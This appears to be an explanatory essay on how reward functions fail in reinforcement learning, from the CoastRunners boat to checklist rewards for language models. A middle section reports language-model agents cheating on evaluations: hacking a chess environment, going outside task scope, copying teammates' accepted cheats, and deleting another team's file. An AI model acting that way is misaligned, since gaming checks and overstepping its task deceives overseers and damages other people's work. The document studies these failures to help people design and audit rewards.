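A wrong weight does harm only when it changes which behaviour scores best. Suppose smooth driving takes 10 minutes with an acceleration penalty of 2, and aggressive driving takes 8 minutes with an acceleration penalty of 6. If the true weight on acceleration is 1, smooth driving has the lower total penalty, 12 against 14. With a weight of w, aggressive driving has the lower total when 8 + 6w < 10 + 2w, or w < 0.5. A designer who sets the weight to 0.6 therefore still gets smooth driving, while a weight of 0.4 produces aggressive driving.

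A reward term that measures the wrong thing can fail whatever weight it is given. Suppose a reward measures average speed, and 19 cars are on a highway while another waits on a ramp to join. If the waiting car merges, it drives at 15 metres per second and the others slow to 20, so the average speed is 19.75. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 24 and the average is 22.8, even with the waiting car counted as zero. Staying on the ramp therefore earns more reward, but if the waiting car takes an hour to complete a 2-kilometre trip, the average trip time for all 20 cars over that distance rises from 102 seconds to 259.

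To tell the types apart, a designer needs the score on each component and some evidence about the outcome that played no part in training:

| Type | Component scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Poor on one component, good on others | Poor in the way that component measures |
| Wrong measure | Good | Poor |
| Narrow scope | Good | Good where the reward applies, poor elsewhere |

Some failures that look like misweighting have other causes. When Liu and colleagues' length reward hurt accuracy, gating that reward helped more than lowering its weight. The agent that kept holding its brick failed to learn to stack, even though stacking was already the best policy under its reward.

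### The boat that never finished

People can disagree about what went wrong even in a famous case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progressing around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

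The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

By OpenAI's account, the game's score was the reward, and nobody had added the points to a reward for finishing. The score had replaced the goal, which makes it a wrong measure. DeepMind later described the points differently, as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy, which would make this the same fault as in the bicycle agent's reward.

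The two diagnoses lead to different fixes. If the agent also had a reward for finishing, the designer could turn the points into changes in a potential function, and going in circles would no longer increase its return. If the points were the only reward, the same change would give every policy the same return, so the agent would have nothing to learn from.

The designer therefore has to add a reward for finishing and choose its weight. Suppose the targets along the course are worth 20 points in total, the circling boat earns 3 points every 5 seconds, and the race stops after a minute. Circling earns 36 points, so finishing must be worth more than 16. If the race can last two minutes, circling earns 72 points and finishing must be worth more than 52. Correcting a wrong measure in this way can therefore introduce misweighting.

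### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues built their nine proxies in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic environment, it raises, lowers or maintains COVID restrictions for a population based on data from Austin, Texas. The diabetes agent chooses a patient's insulin dose every five minutes, and the agent in *Riverraid*, an Atari game, flies a plane over a river. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward.

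| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
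| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces financial cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. When the proxy was average speed, agents with small networks let the controlled cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic on the highway, while agents with large networks stopped the cars on the ramp.

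The epidemic agent's reward covered health and the economy but not politics. Agents with large networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with small ones, before intensive-care wards began to fill. The early restrictions kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted them as politically damaging because the public would see little reason for them.

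In the diabetes environment, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Pan and colleagues judged the proxy from the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though it would suit a patient who mainly wants to avoid emergencies.

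In *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. The shooting penalty turned out to be harmless. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. The average trend across network sizes would not have revealed these agents.

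Checking whether the two rewards rise and fall together is also a poor safeguard. In most cases, they were clearly positively correlated over 30 runs of the same policy, even when that policy had a low true reward. The correlation was usually weaker after training than near the start, but still high.

### What nine cases can support

The true reward fell in one of the four cases of misweighting, three of the four cases of wrong measures, and the only case of narrow scope. These are too few cases to show that misweighting is the mildest fault. If misweightings and wrong measures were equally harmful, four failures spread at random over their eight cases would split one to three or more unevenly about 49% of the time. The single case of narrow scope shows only that such a fault can do harm.

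Pan and colleagues also chose how severe to make each fault, and a smaller penalty for acceleration might have crossed a threshold like the 0.5 in the driving example. The types of fault overlap too. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so one could call it a misweighting, which would change the count to two of five against two of three.

Some of the paper's other results fit poorly with the count. Its summary lists underweighting smooth movement in *Riverraid* as harmless, but a training curve for the same kind of misweighting in that environment shows the true reward rising and then falling. The most likely explanation is that the summary describes the effect of larger networks and the curve describes the effect of longer training. If the curve counts as a failure, misweighting was harmful in two of four cases. The paper's data for testing detectors also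 contain mostly problematic policies from misweighted rewards on two road networks, although the summary lists only one harmful misweighting for traffic.

The experiment does support a narrower conclusion, that a faulty reward can pass every test with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. Other kinds of strength mattered besides network size. In the traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, giving the agent more accurate information through more disease testing had a similar but smaller effect.

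### Detecting a change in behaviour

An abrupt fall gives little warning, and in a real city nobody may be measuring the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy from its actions alone. The program has access to a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that people have judged acceptable. It runs the unknown policy and, every few steps, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

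$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2.$$

If the trusted policy would brake with probability 0.9 and the unknown one with probability 0.1, the distance is 0.4. If their probabilities are equal, the distance is 0. The detector then uses either the mean distance over a run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances. Another version measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

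Each figure below is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Environment and fault | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, narrow scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
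| Bottleneck traffic, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer who doesn't know the fault in advance can't tell which detector to use. The tests were also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier.

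A deeper limitation of these detectors is that they measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it does harm. A policy that manages traffic better than the trusted one also differs from it. A high score is a reason to inspect the policy, but it doesn't show which reward component is at fault.

### Why omitted aims suffer

The epidemic agent's reward measured health and the economy and left out politics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an omission of this kind must end badly. In their model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

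- The designer always prefers more of every attribute, and the proxy reward always rises with every attribute it mentions.
- All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so more of any one of them uses up more of it.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The agent keeps going until the proxy reward is as high as it can be.

If the agent settles in a state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes. That would raise the proxy reward, so the reward wasn't yet at its highest. This happens even if the reward doesn't penalize diversity or well-being, as long as the agent has another use for the resources they require.

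Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy reward is revenue plus engagement. With illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero, optimisation could go like this:

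| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle, the incomplete reward works as the designer hoped, and the true reward rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget allows. After that, the agent keeps giving up more diversity and well-being for smaller gains in revenue and engagement, and the site ends up worse than it began.

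The damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays within budget and above a given level of true reward. Under that condition, for any level of true reward, however low, the agent will end up below it if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

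Suppose the true reward is x + y, but the agent maximises a proxy reward of x alone, under a resource limit of eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Both attributes start at 0. When the agent has pushed y down to −5, x has risen to 0.690 and the true reward has fallen to −4.3. Pushing y down to −10 raises x by only another 0.003, but the true reward falls to −9.3. The agent keeps lowering y long after a person would have stopped, because doing so still lets it increase x.

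In practice, the most important assumption is that the aims compete for the same limited resources. Yu and colleagues' humanoid got no reward for crossing obstacles, but it crossed them because it couldn't otherwise keep up the commanded speed. Omitting an aim is fairly safe when pursuing it helps the agent earn its reward, but not when it takes time, energy or attention away from earning that reward. A designer checking a list of components should therefore ask how much pursuing each missing aim would reduce the agent's reward.

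Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two ways to avoid this loss. One is to forbid the agent to change the attributes that the reward omits. This prevents the loss, but at the starting point in the table it also prevents any gain, since diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. The other is to keep updating the reward so that, at each stage, it covers the attributes that add the most true reward per unit of budget. At the start, another unit of revenue or engagement takes a seventh as much of the budget as another unit of diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. By the middle, another unit of any of the four takes the same amount, and the designer should switch the agent off or choose a new proxy.

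Updating the reward is guaranteed to help only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react and doesn't waste resources. An agent that might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue could do net harm before the first update, so in that worst case the designer's safest choice is never to run it.

### When a partial list is safe

Skalse and colleagues used a cleaning robot to test whether a reward is safe if everything on its list is correct. They called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, so it has eight possible policies. The last row of this table is an added example.

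| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Can a higher proxy reward mean a lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 2, 1.5, 0 | Yes: attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |

If all the rooms matter equally, a proxy reward that leaves out the kitchen is harmless, but one that leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. Giving every room the same weight is harmless when the kitchen is worth 2, but not when it is worth 3. Each of these proxies is a reasonable simplification, and every room it includes does matter.

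Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing on the list. The last row shows that this isn't always enough. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but more than the difference of 0.5 between them, so omitting it can reverse their order. With many components of different sizes, some of these differences will be tiny, so even a minor omission can reverse a ranking.

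The proxy in the first row is also safe only because the robot has so few policies. Suppose the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.6. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, its proxy reward falls to 0.5 but its true reward rises to 1.5. The general result that only trivial proxies are unhackable therefore applies again once random choices are allowed. Skalse and colleagues proved that it holds even among only the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

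A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning the attic can clean the other rooms too without losing any reward. But suppose its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the two other rooms. The best policy under the proxy is then to clean only the attic, for a true reward of 1 instead of 2. The battery is a shared resource limit of the kind in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. With this limit, training will lead to the policy that the proxy wrongly ranks higher.

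Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy itself before deploying it.

### Do more capable agents exploit faults more?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited flaws in the reward more than smaller ones, but the networks they tested were small by current standards and trained on a single task. Evidence from language-model agents is less consistent.

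A 2025 chess experiment by Palisade Research supports the same conclusion. The researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. However, the two models differ in training as well as in ability.

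In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared more models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its tests, a model had to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the evaluation software. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating.

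Results from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026, also suggest that training matters. Its test for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. These are the shares of runs in which eight of the 20 models cheated, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
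|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little. But the newest models are at the top of this table, which suggests that capability alone does not drive cheating.

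None of these tests repeats Pan and colleagues' experiment, which changed the network's size and kept the faulty reward the same. Quite possibly, greater ability lets a model find more exploits while better training makes it less likely to use them. AISI adds that even a constant rate of cheating could become more dangerous, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

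### How much the rate depends on the test

How often current agents cheat varies with the model and the prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports on 22 models that attempted 23 security tasks. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successes involved cheating. Counting those successes as failures lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A broader measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although stricter prompts made four of the models cheat more.

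An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks. NIST cautions that its figures show only what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to avoid this problem by planting exploits in programming tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

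Agents also cheat more after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The models' training did not change, so these differences came from what the agents saw.

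These figures do not identify which component of the reward was at fault, which is their main limitation for someone designing one. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The model's training reward may have had no penalty for such damage, a penalty with too little weight, or one that applied only to other kinds of task. To find out, someone would have to train the same model again and change only the penalty, just as Liu and colleagues changed only the length reward when they added a gate to it.

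## Checklist rewards for language models

A faulty reward component is easier to find when each component is a written sentence. A *rubric* is a weighted list of such sentences, called criteria, that describe a good answer to a prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program turns the verdicts into a reward. Trainers use rubrics for medical advice, research questions and other tasks without an answer key.

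### From a list to a reward

Let g_k be 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. The usual reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric can also contain penalties, such as 5 points for recommending a needless test. Some trainers subtract the 5 points when an answer has the fault, while others add 5 points when it doesn't, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Unless the program also caps the reward, the choice makes no difference under GRPO. The same rubric applies to all the answers in a group, so the two versions differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which cancel out of the advantages.

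Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace checklist rewards to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judged answers by one fixed set of principles. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) gave each prompt its own rubric and trained on the resulting score with GRPO. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of the rubric item scores with a single overall score from a judge that read the whole rubric. Most later work has kept the weighted sum.

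### Making up for a missed emergency

In one training prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks for the cause. The rubric for this prompt has 32 criteria, whose weights total 233. The table below uses four of these criteria and adds one for urgent referral, with an illustrative weight of 10.

Suppose a short answer tells a patient, "Go to an emergency department now, because you may have an internal injury that only an examination can rule out." A long answer discusses possible causes and warning signs but never tells the patient to go.

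| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get urgent care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | No | Yes |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | No | Yes |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common injuries | 7 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 19/44 = 0.43 | 34/44 = 0.77 |

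If these were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would make the long one more likely, even though the judge made no mistake. The long answer misses the referral but gains 25 points in total from three easier criteria, so the referral would need a weight above 25 to reverse the ranking. In the full rubric, a criterion worth 10 is only about 4% of the total, and the model has many more ways to make up for missing it.

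### When the judge gives credit too easily

A judge can also give points for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. To measure how this changed during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Every 25 steps, a panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics.

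The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had marked as unmet at one check and met at the next. They then calculated the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Rejected credits may have risen partly because real improvement slowed, leaving fewer valid new credits. But quality also fell on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters,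 showed the same rise in rejected credits.

The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. On a separate set of answers, the model agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did.

Language models sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by cause. The examples here are illustrations based on the car-accident prompt.

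| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three warning signs and the answer lists two |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer mentions internal bleeding, and the judge infers a referral |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for CT scans of the neck and abdomen, and the answer mentions "tests" |

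GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content rather than the general statements therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

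### A way to tell when to stop

Running a panel of three large models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

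$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right).$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, Δ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would with the rubric.

Rubric-guided answers make a useful target because they are much better by the panel's standards. Before training, the model scored 0.75 on medical prompts when given the rubric and 0.25 when not. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the second score to only 0.38.

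Within each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward did not show when the panel's score peaked, because it kept rising until about the end. The practical benefit of using the gap was small in these runs, though. In medicine, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the highest training reward.

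### Better judging, worse answers

Judging errors are only part of the problem, so a better judge would not fully solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the same model before training. When the three panel members graded with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

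The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. The answers had become almost three times as long. The judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have widened the difference. But the trained model also scored lower on relevance, which those instructions didn't cover.

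Training with the stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine, so judging errors caused part of that loss. The remaining loss did not show up in the self-internalization gap, which kept closing until the end of this run. The gap measures progress towards answers written to satisfy the rubric, and here the rubric was a poor guide to overall quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics contained too few penalties. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it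 met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties.

### What the sum rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

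The trained model answered the five-word prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury an emergency referral in a long response.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the grader. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, by 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and by only 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge. A designer who tests with a model from that family could therefore miss much of the damage.

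The researchers also found a way to look for bad incentives before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
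| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item raises the reward a lot, but recommending a needless test or deleting the main advice changes it no more than harmless rewording does. A designer needs only a judge and some edited answers to run this comparison, which would have exposed the problem before any training.

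### Criteria that must all hold

The last column of the table refers to the researchers' own method, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, which correspond to stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. The scoring within each group is therefore the all-or-nothing product from the section on combining rewards. The group scores are still added together.

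For the car-accident prompt, the groups are recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the examinations to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). A response that misses the referral now loses all 59 points, or 25% of the reward, instead of about 4%.

Grouping also changes which improvements increase the reward most. Suppose a group has five independent criteria, and the model meets each of them half the time. It meets all five, and so earns the group's points, in about 3% of answers. Learning to meet one criterion every time raises this to 6%. But if the model already meets the other four 90% of the time each, the same improvement raises it from 33% to 66%. The model therefore gains much more from mastering the last criterion in a group than from mastering one criterion in a group where it often misses the others.

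Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In the example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent or leaves out advice not to eat or drink. The short answer that sends the patient straight to an emergency department leaves out that advice, so it would earn nothing for the group. With strict grouping, a minor omission can therefore cancel the reward for the most important advice.

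ProRubric brought coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, both better than under the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that a model can still gain reward by adding material, because points earned in one group can make up for failing another. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the weighted sum and 3,000 before training.

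### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

The study's controlled comparisons help separate the two explanations. Each result below averages three training runs, except the untrained model's. The last column gives the share of the 28.1-point loss in appropriateness that each change recovered.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | – |
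| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | – |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | None |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 4% |
| Weighted sum, plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 29% |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 30% |
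| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38% |
| ProRubric, plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 61% |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording is the cleanest test of additive scoring, and it recovered about a third of the loss. Asking for one overall score recovered slightly more, but it is a less clean test because the judge may consider faults that no criterion mentions, which would supply some of the missing penalties. ProRubric also does not separate the effects of additive scoring and missing penalties, because its failure clauses are penalties.

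The same table supports the case for missing penalties. Adding one criterion, which required the model to answer the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking, recovered 29% of the loss with the criteria still combined in a weighted sum. This criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit, although a missing criterion should resemble the real aim.

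Each remedy alone recovered a similar share of the loss, and together they recovered nearly the sum of the two. The rubrics therefore seem to have had both faults. About 40% of the loss remained even with both remedies, so neither explanation is complete.

Ordinary misweighting seems a less likely cause. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those for formatting and duplicates to zero, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into penalties, but appropriateness didn't improve. Shortening the average answer by 42% made almost no difference either, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then reached only 28.4 because the model had changed little.

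How much additive scoring matters also varies by subject. In a separate test with one training run per subject, grouping the original criteria recovered 11.0 of 31.1 lost points in medicine, all 7.4 in general dialogue and 2.6 of 11.2 in science. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, so the model can't meet them just by naming something. In creative and practical writing, the weighted sum caused no loss, and appropriateness rose by an average of 16.0 points over three runs.

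Rubrics can also be useful without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same model to imitate answers, each chosen for having the best rubric score out of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The training harmed other abilities, lowering the score on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%. But the result suggests that a rubric can be good enough to choose among ordinary answers and still fail when a model is trained for hundreds of steps to maximise it.

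### Dropping criteria at random

Other remedies try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is absent. The method scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

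This changes the noise in the learning signal. On average, it only scales down the difference between answers, and GRPO removes that scaling. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 10 points on a single criterion, and another does so by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 0 or 10, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. The learning signal is therefore steadier for broad improvements than for a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why the method works, not as an established explanation.

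They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the largest model's score on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, although GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. These are Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, 8B model | Science, 8B model | Medicine, 4B model | Science, 4B model |
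|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 41.6% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 23.9% | 47.0% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 26.2% | 43.7% |

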